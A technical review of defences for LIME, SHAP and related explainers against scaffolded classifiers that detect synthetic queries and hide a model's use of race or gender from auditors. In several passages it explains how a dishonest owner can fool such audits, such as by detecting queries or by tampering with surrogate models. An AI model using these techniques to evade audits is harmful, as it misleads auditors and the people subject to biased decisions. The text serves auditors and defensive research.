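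A defense has a drawback if it changes the explanations of honest models. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja explained four ordinary classifiers, including a random forest and a neural network, with the original and modified methods and measured the average difference per feature. On COMPAS, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 for gLIME, from 0.01 to 0.05 for gSHAP and from 0.01 to 0.03 for gIME. They call the change considerable for LIME and negligible for the other two. "Negligible" seems to understate the change for gSHAP, because on a synthetic dataset with eight binary features, its scores with the autoencoder differed from SHAP's by up to 0.09. That is more than gLIME with the tree ensemble differed from LIME on the same data.

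IME needs many queries, but a generator can reduce the number. To explain a random forest on COMPAS, the original method needed about 45,000 samples, while the version with the tree ensemble generator needed about 27,000. Across models and datasets, the reduction was roughly 30 to 50%. The errors grew somewhat, from 0.005 to 0.022 in the random forest example, but the reference values came from the original sampling, which biases the comparison in favor of the original method. Even with a generator, IME sends several times as many queries as LIME's usual 5,000, which matters if the model's owner monitors the traffic.

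The quality of the explanations stayed about the same with CTGAN-LIME. Saito and colleagues measured precision, which is how often the model gives the same answer for records that have the same values as the case on the features named as important. Precision rose by two to three percentage points on COMPAS and German Credit and fell by two on Communities and Crime.

### Newer generators

Generators have improved since 2021, and several groups now use them to sample for explainers, though with other aims. Ademi and colleagues replaced LIME's grayed-out image patches with whole new images from normalizing flows and diffusion models. Normalizing flows are invertible networks that map images to simple random numbers and back, while diffusion models build an image by removing noise step by step. They cite the attacks on LIME as a motivation, but they evaluate the quality of the explanations and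 samples and the computation required, not resistance to a scaffolded classifier. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent variants of a text, whereas LIME deletes words and can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad".

Among generators for tabular data, those that can complete a record when some values are fixed come closest to what gSHAP lacks. *Harpoon* (2026), a diffusion model of this type, steers each record toward the data manifold as it removes noise. It could in principle supply the fitted replacement values that Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja proposed. Nobody appears to have tested it, or any other newer sampler, against a scaffolded classifier.

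Developers of table generators do run a similar test. *XGenBoost* (2026) judges its synthetic data by how well a classifier can distinguish it from real data, after 32 rounds of tuning to make the classifier as strong as possible. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) applies three types of classifier to the output of six generators on eleven datasets, then uses explanation methods to find out what made the synthetic records detectable. An attacker could train the same classifiers to detect an explainer's queries.

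An auditor could use such a test to vet a sampler before relying on it. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random synthetic record a higher synthetic score than a random real one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* gives an upper bound on the AUC of $\tfrac12+D-\tfrac12D^2$, which is 0.68 for $D=0.2$. An AUC above 0.68 would therefore prove that the sampler's distance from real data is more than 0.2, but a lower AUC wouldn't prove that it's less, since the attacker may have a better classifier. For gSHAP or gIME, the auditor would have to test the finished hybrids, not the generator's output.

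Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, estimated conditional Shapley values without synthetic inputs. They estimated $v(S)$ directly with a regression that predicts the model's outputs from the features in $S$. They used TabPFN for the regression, a neural network that was pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets and can make predictions on a new table without retraining. In simulations with eight features, TabPFN estimated the Shapley values more accurately than generative samplers, including a variational autoencoder, when the correlation between neighboring features was 0.5 or 0.9.

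Their study concerns accuracy and speed, not deception, but the method could also help an auditor because the regression can learn from the model's answers to real records alone. A query detector would then have no artificial inputs to find.

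## Can LIME and SHAP be repaired without training a generator?

gLIME and gSHAP are only as good as their generators, and a poor generator can leave an auditor no better protected than ordinary LIME does. Four other methods do without one. Neighbourhood SHAP gives more weight to background records that resemble the case. CLIME lets the user rule out certain samples. EMaP restricts the direction of the random noise, and SHLIME multiplies LIME's scores by SHAP's.

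### Neighbourhood SHAP

Kernel SHAP fills in missing features from background records, however little those records resemble the case. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, keep the background data but weight the records by closeness. Their value function is

$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_{l} w_l\, f(x_S,\,x^{l}_{\bar S})}{\sum_{l} w_l},\qquad w_l=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S},\,x^{l}_{\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

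where $x^l$ is the $l$-th background record, $D$ is a distance that counts only the replaced features, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighborhood. With equal weights, this is Kernel SHAP. A hybrid has the case's own values on every other feature, so $D$ is also the hybrid's distance from the case.

Drawing on nearby points helps because a small patch of the data manifold is often simpler than the whole. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate this with data that lie on a ring. If SHAP combines one coordinate from the case being explained with the other from a random point on the ring, the hybrid usually falls off the ring, but it lands very close to the ring when the other point is a near neighbor of the case. They add that the manifold must be "to some extent coherent".

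A few invented houses show the effect on a deceptive model. The house to be explained has 210 square meters and costs 630,000 euros. When size and price fit together, the model outputs 1 for houses over 200 square meters and 0 for smaller ones. When they don't fit, it ignores size and outputs 1 for prices over 600,000 euros. A correct explanation would give size a score of 1 and price a score of 0. The table shows the two hybrids that each background record produces and the scores that SHAP would compute from that record alone.

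| Background record | Case's size, record's price | Record's size, case's price | Score for size | Score for price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m², €150,000 | 210 m², €150,000 | 60 m², €630,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 m², €240,000 | 210 m², €240,000 | 80 m², €630,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 m², €300,000 | 210 m², €300,000 | 100 m², €630,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 190 m², €570,000 | 210 m², €570,000 | 190 m², €630,000 | 1 | 0 |

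The three small houses produce implausible hybrids, which the model detects and answers deceptively. Only the fourth produces ordinary houses, and the model's answers for those two reveal its real behavior. Kernel SHAP weights all four records equally, so the deceptive answers dominate the explanation. The next table shows what happens as the neighborhood shrinks, with size in units of 100 square meters and price in units of 300,000 euros.

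| Bandwidth σ | Score for size | Score for price |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Kernel SHAP) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The method sends the model the same inputs as before, including the implausible houses. The model can still recognize these and return harmless outputs, but those outputs now have very little effect on the score. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that every bandwidth uses the same background records, so trying another bandwidth takes no new queries. ManifoldShap, a related method, goes further and excludes off-manifold inputs from the definition of the score.

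### What a narrow neighborhood costs

The scores in Neighbourhood SHAP add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output in the neighborhood. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the neighborhood shrinks to the case itself and every score goes to zero. For example, if the model uses only size and outputs 1 for a house of 300 square meters and for its close neighbors of 280 and 320, size still gets a score of zero.

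This matters for sensitive features, which are often categories. In the experiments, records in different categories counted as one unit apart. At $\sigma=0.5$, a defendant of another race therefore gets a weight of $\exp(-4)$, about 2% of the weight of an otherwise identical defendant of the same race. When ordinary SHAP replaces only the race of an African American defendant in COMPAS, about 49% of the replacements are of another race. The weighting cuts their share to under 2%, so the model's reliance on race moves the average far less. Race can still rank first if the other scores are even smaller, so an auditor has to compare the scores with one another rather than judge them by their absolute size.

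Narrow neighborhoods also leave few records to average over. In a model of hourly bike rentals, the standard error of the score for the hour of day was about 128 with ordinary Shapley values. With Neighbourhood SHAP, it fell from about 582 to 131 as the neighborhoods widened. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest choosing $\sigma$ so that the closest 25% of the records get no more than 75% of the weight. They also warn that Euclidean distance can be misleading when there are many features.

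They recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths. As the bandwidth shrinks, a scaffolded classifier's decoy should lose importance relative to the sensitive feature, as price does relative to size in the example. But an honest model's scores can also change with bandwidth. On a hot day in the bike data, temperature had a positive score with a wide neighborhood and a negative score with a narrow one. Both scores are reasonable, because rentals rise with temperature overall (a correlation of 0.47) but fall slightly among the hottest days (−0.08). A shift across bandwidths is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove deception.

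### Which of SHAP's properties survive

Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear whether Neighbourhood SHAP still has the properties that justify Shapley values. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues argue in their supplement that it does, because those properties are statements about the value function and hold for any value function, including the one Neighbourhood SHAP uses.

The argument is correct, but an auditor still can't conclude that the model uses a feature because its score isn't zero. One of the properties is that a feature gets a score of zero if adding it never changes $v(S)$. In ordinary SHAP, this covers every feature that the model ignores, but with the weights above, it doesn't. Suppose an honest model outputs 1 for houses over 200 square meters and never looks at price. It is applied to the same 210-square-meter house, and the background contains the house of 190 square meters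 and another of 250 square meters at 750,000 euros. At $\sigma=0.5$, price gets a score of 0.05. This is because when SHAP replaces the price as well as the size, the distance used for the weights includes the difference in price. That puts the larger house further away, so it gets less weight and the average output falls.

This is awkward for Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, who criticize conditional Shapley values for giving scores to unrelated features and present their own method as a way to avoid this when $\sigma$ is small enough. Their supplement contains a simple remedy, though they don't present it as one. Its formula for Kernel SHAP computes one weight for each background record from the distance over all features and uses that weight for every subset. The explanation is then a weighted average of ordinary explanations, each computed against one record. A feature the model ignores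 scores zero in all of them, and therefore in the average, so this version is better for an auditor worried about false accusations.

Local accuracy holds in a weaker form. The scores plus a base value still equal the model's output, but the base value is now a local average that differs from case to case. If two applicants each have a score of 0.2, those scores are measured from different baselines.

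### Evidence against the attack

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested the hybrids and the explanations separately. They trained random forests and boosted decision trees to tell real records from hybrids on four standard datasets, different from the three that Slack and colleagues used. When the background records came from a small neighborhood, the detectors could no longer tell the two apart. The hybrids that receive most of the weight are therefore hard to recognize, even for a detector trained on such hybrids.

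To test the explanations, they rebuilt the attack on COMPAS and used $\sigma=0.5$ to explain the decisions on 10 randomly chosen defendants. The decoy had no effect on the Neighbourhood SHAP scores, and race had a larger share of the total than with Kernel SHAP. This is encouraging, but ten defendants and an average share can't show how often the repair would fail. Dividing each score by the total also hides the shrinkage described above.

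### CLIME

*Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) introduces CLIME, a version of LIME that lets users exclude combinations of features they know cannot occur. The user writes these constraints as a Boolean formula, a statement built from "and", "or" and "not" that is true or false for each possible sample. CLIME then draws only samples that make the formula true, each with equal or nearly equal probability. The rest works as in LIME.

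One example applies rules to records of a bank's telephone campaign. If the bank has never contacted a client before, the time since the last contact must be undefined and the outcome of that contact unknown. Students must be unmarried and under 35. Without these rules, the five most important features for one client were the duration of the call, a housing loan, the number of previous contacts, their outcome, and the time since the last one. With the rules, the number of previous contacts and their outcome dropped out of the top five.

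Shrotri and colleagues then measured fidelity, the share of samples on which the linear explanation and the model predict the same class. Over 100 clients and 10 random forests, fidelity averaged 0.90 without rules and 0.89 with them, so the rules alone did not make the explanations more accurate. It rose to 0.98 when the user also restricted the samples to clients whom the bank had never contacted. However, high fidelity does not protect against the attack. As they note, the fault lies in the model, and an explanation can perfectly match the harmless answers of a scaffolded classifier.

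Rules of this kind would probably not stop a good query detector either, because they remove impossible samples but don't correct how often the remaining ones appear. A rule can exclude a married student, yet uniform sampling still produces a client with five rare characteristics as often as one with five common ones. In real data the first client is much rarer than the second, and a detector can use this difference to recognize the queries.

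Shrotri and colleagues tested a different constraint against the attack. Each sample could differ in at most $h$ features from each of the three real records nearest to the case. The number of features on which two records differ is called the Hamming distance. They reasoned that a detector would struggle to distinguish a real record from one with a couple of changes.

LIME seldom produces samples this close. Suppose a table has 12 features with four bins each. LIME picks every bin at random, so a sample differs from the case in nine features on average, and only about 1 in 27,000 differs in two or fewer. A run of 5,000 samples would usually contain none. LIME's distance weights don't protect it because there are usually no nearby samples to weight more heavily.

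On a discretized version of COMPAS with one decoy, CLIME's explanations changed sharply with the limit:

- At $h=2$, race was the top feature in 60% of cases.
- At $h=5$ and above, the decoy came first almost every time.
- With ordinary LIME, the decoy came first in all 200 explanations.

The top features hardly changed with $h$ for a classifier that was not built to deceive. Shrotri and colleagues therefore suggest comparing explanations with and without the limit to spot a deceptive model. This comparison is probably more useful than the 60% figure, because an auditor can see the top feature switch from race to an irrelevant column, which no single explanation would show. But as in the bike example, honest models can also behave differently near a case and far from it, and results from one honest classifier on one dataset are weak evidence that the test is reliable.

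Carmichael and Scheirer object that someone with expert knowledge has to write CLIME's constraints by hand, and that CLIME works only on discrete data. The first objection applies to rules like the bank's, but is much weaker against the distance limit, which needs only three real neighbors and a number. The second objection applies to both. To use CLIME on income or age, an auditor has to divide the values into bins. When CLIME turns a bin back into a number, it picks a random value from that bin. A detector that uses exact values may then find irregularities that don't appear in the binned table.

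### EMaP

Vu, Mai and Thai (2025), in *EMaP*, change the direction of LIME's noise. They assume that the data lie in or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features, and they perturb records at right angles to it. The algorithm has four steps:

1. It learns a map from the full data to two or three dimensions with UMAP, a standard method for drawing high-dimensional data.
2. It selects a set of pivots, which are the case itself and some real records from each class.
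3. Around each pivot, it estimates the flat surface that best fits the data locally, draws random noise $\varepsilon$, and subtracts the part of the noise that runs along the surface: $\tilde x=x+\varepsilon-\mathrm{Proj}(\varepsilon)$.
4. It sends the results to the model and fits LIME's linear model, with weights based on distances in the two- or three-dimensional map.

The justification comes from topology, the study of features of shape such as holes and separate pieces. Vu and colleagues want the perturbed records to form a cloud with the same shape as the original data. They measure the damage by how much the distances between pairs of points change:

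$$d_J(X,Y)=\min_{\pi}\max_{i,j}\tfrac12\bigl|d(x_i,x_j)-d(y_{\pi(i)},y_{\pi(j)})\bigr|,$$

where $X$ is the original cloud, $Y$ the perturbed one, and $\pi$ runs over all ways of matching their points. Take two points one unit apart and move each by 0.1 in opposite directions. If they move along the line between them, their distance becomes 1.2 or 0.8. If they move at right angles to it, their distance becomes 1.02. The central theorem generalizes this. If every point moves by the same small amount $r$, perpendicular moves always keep $d_J$ below $r$, while some set of moves along the surface reaches $r$.

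The theorem concerns the worst case, so Vu and colleagues used simulations to study the average case. They tested five artificial shapes, the three tabular datasets from the original attack, and two sets of images. For each, they compared the number and persistence of separate pieces and loops in the original and perturbed clouds. On all the real datasets, perpendicular noise did less damage than noise along the surface.

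### Are EMaP's samples realistic?

The geometry of EMaP suggests that it makes samples less in-distribution, although Carmichael and Scheirer describe it as a way to create more in-distribution samples. EMaP moves points at right angles to the data manifold, which is the shortest way off it. The theorem shows that the cloud of points keeps its shape, but this can hold even when every point has left the manifold.

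For example, suppose the population shares in Communities and Crime covered only two groups, with shares of 0.70 and 0.30. A move along the surface gives 0.71 and 0.29, which is a possible community. A perpendicular move gives 0.71 and 0.31, which a detector can recognize as impossible just by adding the shares, since they total 1.02.

Vu and colleagues also have a reason to sample away from the surface. If all samples lie on a line, the explainer can find where the model's decision boundary crosses that line but cannot recover the boundary's direction. This reasoning holds for models that aren't built to deceive the explainer, but the owner of a scaffolded classifier has faked its behavior away from the surface.

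Even so, EMaP reduced detection in their experiments. They trained detectors with full knowledge of the explainer's settings on German Credit, Communities and Crime and the two image datasets. The detectors easily recognized LIME and SHAP samples for images and did somewhat less well for tabular data. Their success rates were much lower for EMaP's samples on all four datasets. The experiments measured only detection, so they don't show how often an EMaP explanation of a scaffolded classifier would rank gender first.

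The direction of the noise is probably not the main reason for the improvement. If noise is equally strong in all directions, a surface of $V$ dimensions contains on average $V/N$ of its squared length, where $N$ is the number of features. That is 2% with 100 features and a two-dimensional surface, as in the simulations on Communities and Crime, and about 0.3% for images with 784 pixels, so subtracting this part barely changes the noise.

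The small size of the noise is a more likely explanation. Vu and colleagues used a radius of 0.0001 for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, where neighboring gray levels are about 0.004 apart. A standard detector can easily overlook such changes, but one that checked whether each pixel had a legitimate gray level would catch them all. The same is true of changes to features, such as race, that can only be 0 or 1.

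Noise this small also reveals little about a model that returns only decisions, because changing race from 0 to 0.0001 will almost never reverse a decision. Any information about race would have to come from the pivots, which are records of real people with different characteristics. EMaP would then come close to fitting a linear model to the decisions on real records, which may be a sound defense but would not rely on topology.

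EMaP doesn't require training a generator, but it must first learn a low-dimensional map of the data. This took 240 to 260 seconds for 60,000 images and under two minutes for tables of about 2,000 records. Each image explanation then took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, about twice as long as LIME. Vu and colleagues say the need for an accurate map is EMaP's main limitation, especially for complex data.

### SHLIME

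Chauhan and colleagues combined the results of LIME and SHAP without changing either explainer. Their method, SHLIME, runs both on the same case and multiplies the two scores for each feature. As detectors improve, SHAP starts to fail earlier than LIME, but it fails gradually while LIME fails abruptly. A combination might therefore keep working as long as LIME does and then decline as slowly as SHAP.

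They tested this on COMPAS with detectors of varying quality. The accuracy of SHLIME's explanations stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then fell more gradually than LIME's. But they acknowledge that the detectors were trained only against LIME or SHAP, not against the combination, which prevents a fair comparison with the two explainers on their own.

Multiplying the two explainers' scores is an odd choice here, because a feature then needs a high score from both to rank high. An attacker who pushes race's score to zero in either one also makes the product zero. Suppose a classifier built against LIME leaves race with a LIME score of 0.01 and the decoy with 0.42, while SHAP, which it doesn't deceive, gives race 0.50 and the decoy 0.01. The products are 0.0050 for race and 0.0042 for the decoy. Race ranks higher, but that order depends on the two scores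 of 0.01, and sampling noise could easily reverse it. It would also reverse if LIME's score for race were exactly zero.

A simple average would give race 0.255 and the decoy 0.215. Chauhan and colleagues rejected averaging because it would lose information when the two explainers disagree strongly. But disagreement is the most valuable information for an auditor, and multiplication discards it too. Baniecki and Biecek report that combining explanations helps against a different attack, which alters an image to distort one particular explanation. The mean of several methods held up better because the attacker had targeted only one of them. This benefit depends on the other methods outweighing the deceived one, which they can't do when the scores are multiplied.

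The product also loses the direction of a feature's effect. SHAP values can be negative, though Chauhan and colleagues treat them as lying between 0 and 1. If both explainers give a feature a negative score, meaning it lowered the prediction, the product is positive. The products also don't add up to the model's output, so local accuracy no longer holds.

An attacker would not need a new kind of detector to defeat SHLIME. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built against SHAP already deceived LIME to some degree. The attacker could also run one detector for each explainer and give the harmless answer whenever either detector flagged an input as synthetic. This would mistake more real defendants for synthetic inputs and so reduce the discrimination, but nobody has measured by how much.

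### How the four compare

| Method | What the auditor must supply | Data types | Evidence against the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood SHAP | Background records, a distance measure, a bandwidth | Tables with numbers or categories; images | COMPAS, 10 defendants: larger share for race than with SHAP |
| CLIME | Logical rules, or a distance limit and three real neighbors | Discrete or binned tables | COMPAS: race first in 60% of cases at the strictest reported limit |
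| EMaP | Real records from each class, a learned map, a noise level | Numerical tables, text as word vectors, images | Weaker detectors on two tables and two image sets; no rankings of features |
| SHLIME | Nothing beyond LIME and SHAP | Whatever both explainers accept | COMPAS: accuracy above 0.8 up to a detector F1 of about 0.75 |

None of these results is as good as gLIME's with the tree ensemble on COMPAS and German Credit. An auditor who can train a good generator has better evidence for doing so than for using any of the four alternatives.

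Neighbourhood SHAP is the best candidate to use alongside other methods, because it can reuse the model outputs from an ordinary SHAP audit. An auditor who has kept those outputs and the background records can recompute the scores at ten bandwidths without querying the model again, so the owner has no new queries to detect.

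## Can Shapley values be redefined to ignore unrealistic inputs?

Neighbourhood SHAP reduces the influence of the model's outputs for implausible hybrids. Other researchers have defined Shapley values so that those outputs don't count at all, so a dishonest owner would gain nothing by falsifying them. In their 2026 survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey still recommend countering the attack this way, by keeping the queries on the data manifold. But the resulting scores no longer show which features a model uses.

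### Two value functions

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, set the interventional and conditional value functions side by side:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x')\bigr].$$

Everything else in the Shapley formula stays the same. For example, if only the size of a large house is known, the interventional function evaluates the model at every price in the dataset, while the conditional function evaluates it only at the prices of houses that size.

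Frye and colleagues explain how someone could manipulate interventional values without changing a model's output on real data. Real features usually obey constraints. Population shares, for example, add up to one, so their sum minus one is zero on every real record. Adding a multiple of that expression to the model's formula leaves its output on real records unchanged. Conditional values also stay the same, but interventional values can change because they are computed on hybrids that break the constraint.

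An owner can exploit this without a query detector. If gender can be worked out from the other features as $x_1=\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_n)$, the owner replaces the model $f$ with

$$\tilde f(x_2,\dots,x_n)=f\bigl(\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_n),\,x_2,\dots,x_n\bigr).$$

The new model never reads gender and makes exactly the same decisions about real people. Its interventional score for gender is zero.

### Two features that always agree

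A small example dataset shows what each version measures. Race and postcode are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and each value has probability one half. The model outputs the postcode. The table lists the inputs, written as (race, postcode), that each value function uses to explain the decision on an applicant at (1, 1).

| Known features | Interventional inputs | $v_{\text{int}}$ | Conditional inputs | $v_{\text{cond}}$ |
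|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Race | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Postcode | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

The interventional score for race is $\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$, and postcode gets the whole 0.5. The conditional score for race is $\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$, and postcode also gets 0.25. The conditional version therefore gives a nonzero score to race, a sensitive feature that the model never uses.

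*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) uses a similar example to argue that conditional values are misleading. In its version, the two features can differ. If they agree 90% of the time, the feature that the model ignores still scores 0.2 for the same applicant, compared with 0.3 for the feature that the model uses.

A model that outputs race instead returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), just as the postcode model does. The two models differ only on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no applicants have those values. A method confined to realistic inputs therefore gets the same outputs from both models and has no basis for explaining them differently, even though one uses race and the other uses postcode.

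Unrealistic inputs can distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses postcode, but they don't help against deception here. Suppose a scaffolded classifier uses race for real applicants, whose race and postcode values match, and postcode for hybrids, whose values differ. With inputs written as (race, postcode), it returns 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 0), and 1 for (1, 1) and (0, 1). A model that uses only postcode returns the same four outputs. No query can tell the two apart, so an auditor would have to look at the code to find out which one the owner had built. The difference doesn't affect applicants, because both models make the same decisions.

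Hybrid inputs are still useful for showing that a model can do without a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* proves that a small aggregate score justifies dropping a feature if the average covers every combination of values that the features can take separately, including combinations that don't occur in the data. This guarantee is about whether the model uses a feature, and conditional Shapley values aren't meant to measure that.

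### Estimating the conditional version

Conditional values are hard to compute because each subset of features needs its own conditional distribution, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Frye and colleagues offer two ways around this.

One method uses a variational autoencoder, as gLIME and gSHAP can. Frye and colleagues add a masked encoder, which learns to produce the full record's compressed form from the known features alone. To estimate $v(S)$, the method feeds the known features to the masked encoder, decodes the result into complete records, and averages the model's outputs for them. Because the autoencoder describes only the data, an auditor can reuse it for other models.

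The alternative is a surrogate model $g$. It receives a real record with the unknown features masked out and learns to predict the output that the examined model gave for the complete record, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl(f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr)^2.$$

The surrogate's best possible prediction is the examined model's average output given the known features, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. As with Olsen and Christensen's regression, the examined model need only receive real records, so a query detector has no artificial inputs to find. The surrogate needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the autoencoder, but each new model requires a new surrogate.

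The surrogate was also more accurate. On a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, Frye and colleagues could calculate the conditional averages directly from the data, with a mean squared error of 0.0436. The error was 0.0441 for the surrogate, 0.0536 for the autoencoder, and 0.0634 for interventional sampling. On US census data, where no direct calculation was possible, the errors were 0.0250, 0.0300 and 0.0344, in the same order.

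Frye and colleagues used the census data to test whether an owner could hide a model's dependence on sex. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output when sex alone changed. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its interventional score for sex fell to zero, but its conditional scores stayed similar to the original's, presumably because it could recover sex from other columns, such as whether someone is a husband or a wife. This supports the claim that conditional values resist manipulation, though the experiment didn't include a scaffolded classifier. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) describes an attack that rigs the choice of background records, but it covers only interventional values and leaves conditional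 ones to future work.

An auditor has to read conditional scores as describing the information each feature carries. Frye and colleagues show that for a perfectly accurate model, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ becomes the probability of the outcome given the known features, so the scores describe the data and not how the model computes its answer. On the drug survey, they trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and scored each feature by how much accuracy it added. These scores agreed with the conditional values of a single forest. But people may not read conditional scores this way. The audit in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that conditional values significantly raised analysts' confidence without improving their accuracy.

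*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found faults in both estimators. When the masked autoencoder was trained on photographs, its samples altered parts that were supposed to stay fixed, such as the color of a truck. The surrogate has a subtler problem. The paper proves that if a surrogate fits its training data as closely as possible, it returns, for each subset of known features, the average output over the records that match the case exactly on those features.

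With continuous features, a case usually matches only itself. Suppose a model uses only race, and every other feature has a different value for each applicant. The surrogate can then return the model's exact output from any one feature, so race scores no higher than the others. Yeh and colleagues simulated a related case with three features, including one that had an extreme value but that the model ignored. Even with 100,000 records, a surrogate gave the ignored feature a higher score than the average of the other two. Strong regularization, which keeps a surrogate from fitting its training data too closely, can prevent this failure. An auditor should at least check the surrogate on a model whose workings are known.

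### Knockoffs

Blesch, Wright and Watson (2023), in *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE*, argue that an auditor doesn't need exact conditional distributions to stop the attack. It is enough that the hybrids look real, and model-X knockoffs provide this. A knockoff $\tilde X$ is a synthetic copy of a whole record $X$ with two properties. Given the original features, it carries no further information about the outcome. It is also exchangeable with the original, so for any set of features,

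$$(X,\tilde X)_{\text{swap}}\;\overset{d}{=}\;(X,\tilde X).$$

Swapping the chosen features between each record and its knockoff does not change the distribution of the pairs.

This property prevents extrapolation. Swapping the features outside $S$ gives the left half of each pair the original values for $S$ and knockoff values for the rest, which is the hybrid that SHAP sends to the model. Because the swap leaves the joint distribution of the pairs unchanged, the hybrids follow the same distribution as real records. A detector therefore cannot flag a larger share of hybrids than of real applicants. The same batch of knockoffs also works for every subset, which avoids estimating a separate distribution for each.

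Blesch and colleagues repeated the German Credit attack on 99 test applicants, with ten sequential knockoffs for each, generated one feature at a time from a regression on the others. The detector classified every real applicant as real, so the model applied its discriminatory rule to all of them. The loan rate appeared to be the most relevant feature with ordinary SHAP, but the explanations with knockoffs revealed the importance of gender for most applicants.

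That detector had learned from hybrids made with cluster centers, so Blesch and colleagues trained new detectors on knockoff hybrids. The owner then faced a trade-off. A detector that rarely flagged real applicants left gender near the top of the explanations. One that flagged inputs freely moved the loan rate higher in the explanations but also gave many real applicants the unbiased decision. One would expect this if the hybrids are nearly indistinguishable from real records.

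SAGE uses Shapley values to score how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. In 500 simulations with four features, the attack on standard SAGE succeeded once the correlation between features reached 0.5. With weaker correlations, the hybrids were too realistic for the detector to recognize. SAGE with knockoffs exposed the sensitive feature at every correlation from 0 to 0.9.

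Knockoffs depend on too much information. A knockoff of an applicant reflects all of the applicant's features, including those that SHAP is supposed to treat as unknown. Blesch and colleagues point out that the replacement values therefore vary too little and that the scores are likely to be too small.

In the race and postcode data, race always equals postcode, and a swap must preserve that. The knockoff's race must therefore equal the applicant's postcode, which equals the applicant's own race. Every knockoff is then an exact copy of the applicant, so $v(S)$ is the same for every subset and both features score zero. Blesch and colleagues conclude that only a fair model can pass an audit with knockoffs, but a model that used race alone would pass here. They concede that an owner could lower a sensitive feature's score by adding features that correlate with it.

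### Can an owner still move conditional values?

Yeh and colleagues dispute the claim that conditional values resist manipulation. They call a value function strongly $T$-robust if, for any two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ and any data density $p$,

$$\max_x |f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\epsilon\quad\text{implies}\quad |v_{f_1}(S)-v_{f_2}(S)|\le T\epsilon\ \text{ for every } S.$$

The condition lets an owner change the model a lot where data are rare but only a little where they are common. A robust value function should change only a little in response. Yeh and colleagues prove that neither conditional values nor interventional values computed from a single baseline record meet this standard for any finite $T$.

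The proof uses two independent features that each follow a standard bell curve. The original model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The altered model does the same but adds 1 whenever $x_2$ equals 4. That value is so rare that the weighted change, $|f_1-f_2|\,p$, is at most about 0.00005. But when the method explains a case with $x_2=4$ and treats that value as known, every input it averages over has $x_2=4$, however rare that value is. The value function therefore changes by 1, so $T$ would have to be about 19,000. Moving the altered value further into the tail can make the required $T$ arbitrarily large.

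The proof is correct but has little bearing on deception. The altered model gives a different output for the case being explained, so an accurate explanation should change. No explanation that keeps local accuracy for every case, however rare, can meet the definition. When all features are known, $v$ equals the model's output for the case, and the definition allows that output to change by $\epsilon/p(x)$, which grows without limit as cases become rarer.

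Averaging over real cases gives a more reassuring result. For exact conditional values, the triangle inequality and the rule for averaging conditional averages give

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl|v_{f_1}(S)-v_{f_2}(S)\bigr|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\bigl|f_1(x)-f_2(x)\bigr|$$

for every subset $S$. Each Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such terms, so on average it moves by at most twice the right-hand side. If two models return only decisions and disagree on 1.5% of real cases, a feature's conditional score moves by at most 0.03 on average. Interventional values have no such limit, as the race and postcode models show: they agree on every real case, yet their interventional scores are reversed.

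Yeh and colleagues also ran an attack on census data. They trained a network with a built-in bias by sex, then retrained it to depend on sex in the opposite direction wherever they estimated the data density to be low. The original and retrained networks made the same prediction for over 99% of test records. After retraining, the interventional score for sex turned negative, and sex's share of the conditional scores fell by more than half.

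This warning is real, but it applies to estimated values. Yeh and colleagues counted density as low when it was under a tenth of the top of their scale, and such a region can include plausible records. With 12 independent bell-curve features, for example, 97% of records have less than a tenth of the peak density. They also tampered with the surrogate, leaving the examined model unaltered, and the surrogate's validation error hardly changed (0.0278 before and 0.0277 after). An auditor can avoid this tampering by training the surrogate personally instead of accepting the owner's.

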